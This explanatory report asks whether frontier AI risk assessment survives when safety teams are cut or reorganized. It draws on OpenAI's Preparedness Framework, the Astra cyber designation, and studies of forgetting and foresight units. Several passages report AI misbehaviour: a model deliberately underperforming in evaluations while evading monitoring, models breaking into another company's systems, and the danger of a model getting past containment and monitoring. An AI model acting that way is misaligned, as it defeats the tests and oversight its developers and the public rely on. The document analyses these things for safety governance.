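# Does frontier AI risk assessment survive when safety teams are cut or reorganized?

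## What is frontier risk assessment, and what would count as its survival?

Frontier risk assessment examines whether a frontier model could cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Severe harms include helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. AI companies do much of this assessment on their own models. Many have published a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing nonprofit METR, lists what these frameworks tend to share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and some arrangement for oversight.

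Several companies have dissolved, split or moved the teams that did frontier risk assessment. To tell whether the work survives such a change, we need to know what it consists of and who is responsible for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a useful example because it has published two versions of its rules, and only the earlier one gave the job to a named team. The second and current version is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no third version had appeared publicly by early December.

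### From a list of dangers to a release

Risk assessment begins with choosing which harms to worry about. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to the harm. The harm must be severe, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means models speeding up AI research.

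OpenAI studies five more areas, called Research Categories, for which it has not yet set formal thresholds. They include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company says it cannot fully study outside a classified setting.

Each tracked area needs a threat model, a description of how the capability could lead to a specific severe harm. OpenAI derives two capability thresholds from the threat model. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a route without precedent. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model can, among other things, let an expert develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous ones on the US government's list.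 For self-improvement, High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that, for several months, a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Under its own rules, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards during development too, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level.

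Next, OpenAI runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous area. It uses two kinds. Every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that serves as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, which can include expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and outside testers. The difficult part is getting the model to show everything it can do. Attackers will try many tricks, so the testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best software tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The scores, with any caveats, go into a Capabilities Report.

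If the model has crossed a threshold, somebody must judge the safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could still occur, matches each with a protection, and estimates the remaining risk. The report must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, one that does harm of its own accord. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, finds this structure more sensible than that of the earlier version but objects that OpenAI never states how much assurance the safeguards must provide. This matters for staffing because, when a rule requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the assessment can be no better than the people who decide what is sufficient.

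Risk assessment continues after a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for Californian and European law, describes monitoring for misuse after launch, a plan for responding to incidents, and a decision every six months on whether to update the risk report for the company's most capable models. Someone also has to look for dangers that are not on the list. This task is the hardest to schedule, because there is no threshold or test for a danger nobody has described.

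### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, approves the threat models and reads both reports. It can recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. They may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". They also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

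The sequence first ran in public at the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing that followed. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and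 judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the model reached that level before the update. It is also unclear who made the August finding. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted at the time that the company had not named anyone.

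### From a named team to a process

Under the earlier rules, a dedicated OpenAI team called Preparedness did the technical work. OpenAI had announced in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit that it was setting up the team, and the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, listed the team's duties (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2 does not mention a Preparedness team. The closest references are to "our team", which develops the evaluations, and a "safety organization leader", who shares oversight of the framework with the advisory group.

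| Task | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and run evaluations | Preparedness team | "Our team", without a name |
| Forecast how risks will change | Preparedness team | No named owner |
| Look for risks not on the list | Preparedness team | No named owner; periodic review of categories |
| Report on the overall state of risk | Preparedness team, monthly, to the advisory group, executives and board | No standing report; a Capabilities Report for each covered model |
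| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Oversee | Board of directors | Board's Safety and Security Committee |

The bottom half of the table hardly changes. The changes are in the rows for work that someone must do before anyone can make a recommendation or decision.

The Preparedness team continued to exist after version 2 of OpenAI's rules dropped its name in April 2025. OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, still mentions a "Head of Preparedness", but only among the officials who may propose changes (OpenAI, 2026). It makes two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for obeying the law. To end the team under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to amend them, which ordinarily meant submitting a written case to the advisory group and letting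 the board see the matter. Under version 2, it can end, split or rename the team without amending the rules, and nobody outside the company could point to a broken promise.

This exposes some tasks more than others. Under version 2, a planned release triggers tests and a report to the committee, but nothing similar triggers a forecast or a search for dangers that nobody has listed. In 2023, the team had to report to its superiors every month, whether or not there was a model to launch.

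A rule built around a process still has advantages. Naming a team doesn't guarantee that it has enough staff, and three overworked people would have satisfied the 2023 text. A process can also let the work move to wherever the expertise is as a company grows, and the engineers who build a safeguard may know its weaknesses better than a central team does. Version 2 is also more demanding in places, since it requires a dedicated report on safeguards. The removal of the team's name therefore proves little about the quality of the work, but outsiders can no longer infer from the rules that any particular group is doing it.

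### What can happen to a team

When a company dissolves a team, the team's tasks continue only if others take them over. When it splits a team's tasks among several teams, each task may still be done very well, but the risk is that no one handles questions that span two teams. A company can also move a whole team into another department, where the same people run the same tests. The team's reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to, then matters most because those managers can cut its budget or withhold its findings.

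A safety team can lose staff without being reorganized. The company doesn't replace people who resign, or it lends staff to an urgent product quarter after quarter. Because the organization chart stays the same, outsiders will find this the hardest case to detect. It may also do more damage than an orderly split in which every task gets a new owner.

For the survival of risk assessment, what a reorganization is called matters less than which tasks have a dedicated owner, meaning a person or team that has those tasks as its main job and is accountable for them. For example, OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but TNW found no dispute that senior staff in separate subject areas are now responsible for the work.

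### Five tests of survival

The simplest test is continuity, meaning whether someone still does the work. If a company promises to release capability results with every major model, and does so with the next one, the work has continued.

Competence is how well the assessors do their work, and it has become harder to judge as models have improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without being caught. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers missed something. Telling these apart takes skill that a written procedure does not supply.

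Coverage concerns risks that are new or that cut across subjects. For example, OpenAI warns in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction could get past the company's own containment and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each competently test their part of that danger without either assessing the combination. The list of tracked risks can also be too short. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, objects to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework in 2025 and argues that a company should track risks long before they become problems.

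Risk assessment also involves independence, the freedom to reach unwelcome findings. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is Critical a week before launch, and the manager who sets that evaluator's pay has promised the launch date to the chief executive. The finding could come out milder than it should, even if nothing is wrong with the procedure.

The last test is effect, whether the work changes decisions. The Astra pause of 7 August passes, since OpenAI tied it directly to its evaluations. A better-known pause is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stopping part of the company's training for two weeks, but this followed an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the pause was a response to that incident, it doesn't show whether OpenAI's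 risk assessment would have stopped the training beforehand.

### Why publications are weak evidence

Most of what outsiders know about frontier risk assessment comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. A card shows that somebody ran tests and wrote up the results, which is continuity. Alone, it shows little else, because almost anyone can run automated tests once a good team has built them. A company could lose everyone who built its tests and still publish full tables of results for several releases, while the tests slowly fell behind the models.

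Errors are also hard to see from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. On 22 September the company corrected the card's figures for HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had run them with the wrong configuration. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the correction, but for nineteen days readers had little way to tell that the figures were wrong.

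An unwelcome result in a card is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI disclosed in the same document that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left that out, so the disclosure suggests some independence. It does not show what else the assessors found, how strongly they first worded their findings, or whether the launch would have gone ahead whatever they wrote. Evidence on those points has to come from people who saw the work done, outsiders who can repeat the tests, and decisions that went against the company's interests.

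## What does research say happens to work that loses its dedicated staff?

When a company dissolves a risk team and hands its tasks to product teams, the people who take on those tasks usually have other work already. Whether they do the extra work depends on what the company rewards, and how well they do it depends on what they know. Economists have studied both questions for decades, though in shipyards, ambulance companies and schools, not AI companies.

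### One person, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of how people divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Earlier models mostly dealt with a worker who has one task, so a stronger reward simply brings more work. When a worker has several tasks, a reward for one also draws attention away from the others. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

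In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost for it. The employer cannot see effort, only a noisy measure of the results, and for some tasks there is no measure at all. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. A commission on a noisy measure makes the worker's income unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. The best contract therefore maximises

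B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where t is the list of efforts, B their value to the employer, C their cost to the worker, α the list of commissions, Σ the noise in the measures and r the worker's dislike of risk. The worker responds by adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. If all tasks are equally tiring, a worker on commission will do two of them only if both pay the same at the margin.

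A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. An engineer puts effort s into shipping a product and effort r into risk work, at a personal cost of (s + r)²/2. The engineer earns 1 per unit of shipping and 0.2 per unit of risk work, perhaps because everyone notices a launch and few people can recognise a good threat model. The engineer's net gain is

s + 0.2r − (s + r)²/2.

Moving a unit of effort from shipping to risk work lowers the engineer's pay by 0.8 and leaves the cost unchanged, so the engineer sets r = 0. The gain is then s − s²/2, which is highest at s = 1. A specialist who does only risk work has no better-paid task to switch to, and gains 0.2r − r²/2. This is highest at r = 0.2, so the specialist does a little risk work.

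Equal rewards remove the problem. If both tasks pay 1 per unit, the engineer still supplies one unit of effort in total but no longer cares how it is divided, and will follow an instruction to spend half of it on risk work. The company then gets risk work without a specialist. Embedded staff, meaning people who assess risks from inside a product team, may even achieve more than specialists if their colleagues listen to them more. Suppose that colleagues act on 80% of the findings of embedded staff and on 50% of those of a separate specialist. With two employees, the results are:

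| Arrangement | Pay per unit of risk work | Shipping done | Risk work done | Risk work acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both employees do both tasks | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One specialist for each task | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both employees do both tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One specialist for each task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Embedding works better when pay is equal, because colleagues act on more of the findings, but it produces no findings when pay is unequal. The percentages are assumptions, and we need the evidence on reporting lines to tell whether colleagues listen more to insiders.

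The example is too stark because its engineer would do no risk work even at a rate of 0.99, whereas real people care about their work, and some join safety teams because they worry about the risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point and will do that much for a fixed wage. The best contract may then contain no bonus. They prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care and courtesy are not. If the job is worthless without care, a bonus for finishing on time does harm, because the contractor would put all the effort into speed. On a flat wage, the contractor is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The equivalent at an AI company would be to remove launch bonuses for anyone who also assesses launches.

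An employer can also protect a task by removing work that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should restrict a worker's other activities most tightly when performance in the main job is hardest to measure. A rule that bars managers from lending risk assessors to an urgent launch would be one such restriction, and it would be easier to create than a reliable measure of good risk assessment.

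Holmstrom and Milgrom then divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They find that each task should have one responsible person, because two people whose pay depends on the same noisy measure must both be compensated for the risk. They also find that one worker should handle the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker commissions and a lighter load, while the other handles the easiest. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. These results support giving risk work a dedicated owner, but not necessarily a separate department. A specialist who works in a product team and has no stake in the launch date would fit both findings.

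Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this part of the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since an employer cannot always separate quality from output. It also leaves out tasks that make each other easier. An engineer who has just built a safeguard may already know where it is weak and can test it with little extra effort. Elsewhere in the paper, they show that the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when two tasks help each other in this way. This supports involving builders in testing safeguards, but it gives less reason to rely on them to find dangers that nobody has listed, because building a product teaches little about those.

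The evidence cited for the model fits it but concerns pay. In fast food, a franchise owner keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. Under the model, this is because the value of the restaurant itself is hard to measure, and a manager on commission might neglect it. Neither this evidence nor the other evidence cited, on sales forces in the electronics industry, involves a team that can delay its own company's product.

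The model can therefore help identify which tasks at AI companies are most at risk, but not how much effort those tasks will lose. A busy product team will probably still run a capability evaluation that is required before a launch, because it has a deadline and a visible result. A search for new dangers has neither, so the team is more likely to neglect it. Risk assessment could then appear intact for a long time while covering fewer dangers.

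### How fast know-how disappears

People who inherit a task may be willing to do it and still lack the skill. Economists call the loss of such skill organizational forgetting, and they usually model it with one equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t).

K is the organization's stock of know-how, q is the experience it gained in the latest period, and λ is the share of the old stock it keeps each period. If the work stops, q is zero and the stock shrinks to λᵗ times its starting size after t periods. If the work continues at a steady rate, the stock settles at q/(1 − λ). So if a company runs half as many evaluations as before, its know-how gradually falls to half the old level, and it falls faster when λ is low.

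Researchers can estimate λ even in an organization that is improving. FT中文网's *How economies forget* explains that they compare how well old and recent work predict today's productivity. The better last month's work predicts it compared with work from two years ago, the more the organization has forgotten.

The best-known estimates come from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990) that the yards lost know-how very quickly. If a yard stopped building and kept 75% of its know-how from each month to the next (λ = 0.75), it would have about 3% left after a year. The economist César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their range as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At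 15%, a yard would still have only 14% left after a year.

These numbers did not hold up well when Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in the types of ship the yards were building. His rates of forgetting were much smaller, and he concluded that they "may well be zero". Both Hidalgo and FT中文网 give his estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave a yard with 48% to 69% of its know-how after a year. The two studies of the same shipyards disagree about whether a yard would lose nearly everything in a year or perhaps a third to a half, and the true loss may be smaller still.

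Some of what looks like forgetting may be disruption. The Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* describes research on aircraft production by the economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues, two of whom had worked on costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. When production slows, an assembly line can become less efficient for reasons unrelated to memory. Kleiner and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overstated forgetting, and that the loss is smaller where managers keep the knowledge of how to run production. A reorganization could similarly disrupt risk assessment. A bad first quarter after a reorganization might reflect missing passwords and unclear duties, which a company can fix, rather than lost skill.

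None of these studies could follow individual workers, so they could not separate the fading of skills among workers who stayed from the loss of workers who left. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) could separate the two because it used records of ambulance runs to accidents and injuries in Mississippi that identify the paramedic on each run. It measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. Dispatchers send whichever crew is near and free, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get the easier cases, and differences in speed are more likely to reflect experience.

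David and Brachet found that an ambulance company keeps about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about one-fourth of it after a year. Each quarter, the company kept 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed and only 37% of the experience of those who had left. Over a year, those rates leave about 35% and 2%. Departures accounted for about 62% of the lost experience. New paramedics seemed to add to the company's experience as quickly as veterans did, although this estimate was imprecise. When a veteran was replaced, the company therefore lost mainly the past experience that the veteran took away.

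David and Brachet also found that rates of hiring and departure were a poor guide to what a company had lost, because one company may lose a veteran while another with the same turnover loses a beginner. An AI company could likewise report the same number of safety staff after losing its most experienced evaluators. David and Brachet also found that experience with medical emergencies, such as strokes, had no reliable effect on how quickly paramedics dealt with injured patients. If skills transfer so poorly between two kinds of ambulance call, a good software engineer may not become a good evaluator of biological risks by taking over the tests.

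Even so, a large loss of experience may reduce performance only slightly. By David and Brachet's estimates, a paramedic with a quarter of a colleague's effective experience would take about 5% longer, or roughly two minutes on an average 36-minute run, though that delay can matter to an injured patient. No one has published a comparable figure for capability evaluations, where a missing skill might slow testers a little or cause them to miss a dangerous ability altogether.

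Other industries lose much less knowledge. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and reports "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a carmaker. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of those from deliberate improvement projects. They lost less when the knowledge was built into technology than when it was held in routines or by people.

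| Setting | Share of know-how left after a year |
|---|---|
| Liberty shipyards, at λ = 0.75 a month | 3% |
| Liberty shipyards, at the 3–6% monthly loss attributed to Thompson | 48–69% |
| Ambulance companies, all experience (David and Brachet) | 24% |
| Ambulance companies, experience of staff who left | 2% |
| Ambulance companies, experience of staff who stayed | 35% |
| Car-parts suppliers, quality gains | About 84–87% |
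| Architectural engineering firm | Nearly all |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Frontier risk assessment probably falls somewhere between the ambulance companies and the engineering firm, depending on the task. Test software, past results and written threat models stay on the company's servers when people leave, much like an engineering firm's drawings. Getting a model to show everything it can do depends more on personal skill, so more is lost when an expert leaves.

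Stored knowledge can also go out of date without anyone forgetting it, as tests do when models become too capable for them. Having AI do more of the assessment would not necessarily solve this. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) argues that traditional rule-based software helps an organization preserve what it knows, while machine-learning systems create new risks of losing it because their predictions depend on historical data. The argument is theoretical and concerns organizations in general, but it applies with some force here because a new model's dangerous abilities may be the ones missing from earlier data.

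These rates also affect how soon outsiders should expect to see damage. Two months after a team breaks up, a company would still have 56% of its know-how at the fastest shipyard rate, and 88% to 94% at the rates attributed to Thompson. OpenAI finished assessing Astra within about two months of the disputed breakup of its Preparedness team, so forgetting would have had little time to show. An assessment a year or two later by people who never worked with the original team would be a much better test of forgetting.

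### Procedures that outlive the work

A company can keep a procedure after losing both the effort and the skill behind it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, customers and the public regard them as proper, whether or not the structures help with the work. An organization with the expected departments, plans and reports looks legitimate, and legitimacy brings it money and support.

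When an expected procedure gets in the way of daily work, an organization would lose legitimacy by dropping it but spend time and money by following it closely. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often respond by separating the procedure from the work, which they called decoupling. The procedure stays on paper and in public, while staff do the work however they find practical. Managers avoid close inspection because it might reveal the gap, and goals become vague enough for almost any result to meet them. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, a hospital's goal changes from curing patients to treating them, and a school's goal changes from producing learning to producing students.

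Meyer and Rowan attribute much of this to good faith, since each person assumes that colleagues are doing their part. The same thing could happen in risk assessment. A product team might run the automated tests and fill in the report, trusting that a specialist elsewhere has checked whether the tests are still difficult enough. The specialist, who now has three other duties, might assume that the product team would have mentioned a problem. The advisory committee would then get a complete report and recommend release. Before the reorganization, a dedicated team would have had the time to notice that nobody had checked the tests and a reason to complain about it.

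Meyer and Rowan's article presents a theory with illustrations and does not estimate how often decoupling occurs. They expected it mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge an organization's output. Frontier risk assessments vary in how easily outsiders can check them. If a company reports that a model cannot exploit a known software flaw, an outsider with access can repeat the test, and an attacker may soon prove the company wrong. If it reports that the remaining risk of a biological catastrophe is acceptably low, years may pass without any event that shows whether the assessors were careful.

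A formal rule can also continue to affect real decisions, as OpenAI's did when the company paused some work on Astra. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives outsiders a reason to look for such decisions and give little weight to the number of reports.

### What remains of a programme after its funding ends

Public health researchers have come closest to measuring how much work survives after its dedicated staff leave. Governments and charities often pay for a health programme for a few years and then stop. The project staff leave, and the clinic, school or community group that hosted the programme decides what to keep. This resembles a company dissolving a team, because the organization continues without the people whose main job was the programme.

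In *Is Sustainability Possible?* (2005), evaluation researcher Mary Ann Scheirer reviewed 19 studies of health programmes in the United States and Canada. Researchers in these studies typically returned to the sites after the initial funding had ended and asked what was still running. In most of the studies, a majority of sites had kept at least one part of the programme. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, because a clinic that dropped a programme's counselling sessions and still handed out its leaflets would meet it.

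Scheirer found that programmes were more likely to survive when the host organization could modify them, when someone inside championed them, when they fitted the organization's mission and procedures, when staff or clients could easily see the benefits, and when other organizations supported them.

Shannon Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues found less encouraging results in a much larger review, *The Sustainability of New Programs and Innovations* (2012). In the 125 studies they covered, sites more often kept part of a programme than all of it, even when they had at first put all of it in place. The reviewers could not give a single survival rate, because the studies defined survival differently and many relied on what staff said about their own work. The influences they found included the programme's design, its setting, money and staffing, and continuing support such as training.

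In *The Sustainability of Public Health Interventions in Schools* (2020), Lauren Herlitz and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of 18 school health programmes whose start-up funding or outside help had ended. No programme survived in full. One disappeared completely, and some schools or teachers kept parts of each of the others. They found no clear link between the evidence that a programme worked and whether it lasted. Support from senior leaders helped, as did teachers' confidence in delivering the programme and their sense that it benefited students. Staff turnover, a lack of training and short budgets hurt. Pressure to put academic results first also hurt, which is an example of the multitask problem, because schools measured academic results but not teachers' work on the health programmes.

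The studies in these reviews seldom compare programmes that lost their staff with similar programmes that kept them, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, as enthusiasm faded or needs changed. The reviews show that partial survival is normal after support ends, but not how much of the decline was caused by losing staff.

The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect, and in some respects too pessimistic. A school that loses a grant may have no money to continue, whereas a leading AI company can usually afford a few dozen evaluators if its leaders want them. Some of the AI work also has legal backing, which few school health programmes have. Work that a law or a published framework requires is more likely to continue than the health studies suggest.

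Two of Scheirer's five influences are less favourable to risk assessment. Teachers can see that students enjoy a health programme, but the benefit of risk assessment is a disaster that does not happen, while everyone waiting for the launch can see the delay it causes. Adaptability can also be a drawback. A health programme that a clinic has trimmed to fit its routine may still help patients. But if a company trimmed its risk assessment in the same way, keeping the automated tests and dropping the slow laboratory studies and the search for new dangers, its programme would still count as having survived by the most common standard in Scheirer's review, which requires only that at least one part continue.

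## What happened when companies and governments closed foresight units?

A foresight unit is an office that looks for future risks and opportunities. Some units write scenarios, which are contrasting stories about possible futures, while others scan research, news or intelligence for early signs of change. The work resembles the part of frontier AI risk assessment that searches for dangers not already on a list. Companies and governments have closed many of these units, usually after a change of leader, a budget cut or an election. Any of these events could have changed the work even if the unit had stayed open.

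### How Shell kept its scenario team

The oil company Shell has run the best-known corporate foresight unit since around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led much of the early work, explained the method in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). His team first separated what was bound to happen from what was uncertain. It then wrote a few internally consistent stories about the uncertain part and showed managers what each would mean for the decisions they faced.

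In the early 1970s, most of the industry expected the oil-producing countries to keep pumping as much oil as customers wanted. Wack's team examined each producer and noticed that some, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which gave them little reason to pump more. In 1972 the team showed Shell's directors scenarios that included a sharp price rise. The next year Arab producers cut supplies, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

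By Wack's account, many managers found the scenarios interesting but only a minority acted on them before the crisis, although popular accounts credit the scenarios with Shell's success afterward. He concluded that planners had to find out what managers already assumed and challenge those assumptions. Arie de Geus, a later head of planning, described one such attempt in *Planning as Learning* (1988). In 1985, when oil cost about $28 a barrel, the planners asked managers to suppose that the price had fallen to about $15 and to work out what governments, competitors and Shell itself would do. By April 1986 the price had fallen to about $10.

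Shell's team survived Wack's departure in 1982 and several changes of leader, size and place in the company. It had access to the top directors, and it recruited people from the operating businesses, who kept the habit of thinking in scenarios when they went back. As the company's worries changed, the team moved from studying oil prices to globalization and then to climate policy. In 2025 Shell published a new set of scenarios on energy and artificial intelligence.

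Even with its long-running scenario team, Shell was unprepared in 1995 for the protests and boycotts that followed its attempt to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. The team may have lasted partly because it could not stop projects, which gave Shell's managers less reason to resent it than product managers have to resent safety evaluators.

### General Electric and the case for line managers

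Many companies admired General Electric's planning system when Jack Welch became chief executive in 1981. Planners at headquarters and in the divisions gathered forecasts and wrote thick plans for executives to review. Welch cut the central planning group from 58 people to 33, as *BusinessWeek* reported in 1984, and removed many more planners from the divisions. Business heads then discussed much shorter plans with him directly.

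A mistake by planners in the company's appliance business had given him a reason. They saw in their data that houses and families were getting smaller, and concluded that customers would want smaller refrigerators. They had little contact with builders and shops, so they did not learn that kitchens were staying the same size, or that working women wanted large refrigerators to shop less often. The company lost time designing appliances that few people wanted.

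The management scholar Henry Mintzberg turned such stories into a general criticism in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (1994). He thought planning departments made three mistakes: they believed they could predict the future, they tried to make strategy at a distance from the business, and they expected a formal procedure to produce insight. In his view, managers who deal with customers and factories every day pick up information that never reaches a planner's report. He still wanted companies to keep some planners to supply analysis, question managers' assumptions and notice good strategies already emerging in the business.

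The refrigerator story supports handing work to line managers when they are the people most likely to hear the relevant news. It is weaker evidence for doing so when the danger is one that no customer will mention. Busy line managers may also neglect slow threats unless someone makes them look. In 1999, Welch made them look by ordering each business to set up a team to imagine how an internet company could destroy it. He could do this without a planning department, but the exercise depended on a chief executive who wanted the answer.

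General Electric's value rose greatly under Welch, who also sold businesses, cut more than 100,000 jobs and expanded the company's finance arm. In 2008, seven years after he left, the finance arm needed government guarantees for its debt. Too much else had changed for either outcome to be good evidence about the effects of the planning cuts.

### Does foresight improve a company's results?

In *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum tried to answer this question using several dozen large, mostly European companies, which they assessed in 2008. They estimated how much foresight each company needed, based on how complex and changeable its surroundings were, and compared this with how developed its foresight practices were. They called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it did too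 little, and "neurotic" if it did too much.

Seven years later, the vigilant companies were 33% more profitable than the sample average, and their market value had grown by 200% more. These figures are relative, so if the average company earned 12% on its sales, a vigilant one would have earned 16%. Companies that fell short of their needs did 37% to 108% worse than average, depending on the measure and the size of the shortfall.

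The seven-year gap means that good results in 2015 cannot have caused good foresight in 2008, but good management could have caused both. Companies that went bankrupt or merged before 2015 are also hard to include, and with only a few dozen companies, chance could have affected the findings, especially since the study began in a financial crisis year. Rohrbeck and Kum did not follow companies that closed their foresight units, so their figures don't show what happens after a closure.

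The category of neurotic companies is useful because a company in a stable industry may spend too much on foresight and lose little by cutting it. The AI industry is not stable, so this exception probably doesn't apply to AI companies.

### Congress closes its technology office

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain to its members the likely effects of new technologies. The office opened in 1974 and closed in 1995, when it had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, on subjects from acid rain to genetic testing.

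A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved the office's projects. For each assessment, the staff recruited a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, wrote a draft and sent it to many more reviewers. The panel advised the staff but did not have to agree with the report. Each report set out several policies and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress.

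This method gave the office some protection when its findings were unwelcome. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who doubted that space weapons could provide a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles, a prospect President Reagan had raised the year before. Defence officials wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but it asked outside experts to review the work and, with their support, stood by it.

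Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its assessments often took more than a year, too long for a Congress that might vote in a month, and that other agencies did similar work. Some Republicans also considered the office hostile to their party. After Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections, Congress stopped funding the office. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

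Other bodies took over parts of the work. The Congressional Research Service answered members' questions, and the National Academies, a private body of leading scientists, wrote long studies when the government paid for them. Neither had a board with equal numbers from both parties to choose its subjects and protect it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the closure, and then produced only about one a year for many years. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team, which grew from about 50 people to more than 100.

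Supporters tried several times to revive the old office. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million for it, but the money was cut in negotiations with the Senate. A review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead. By then, 24 years after the office closed, the GAO team had become a serious alternative to reviving it.

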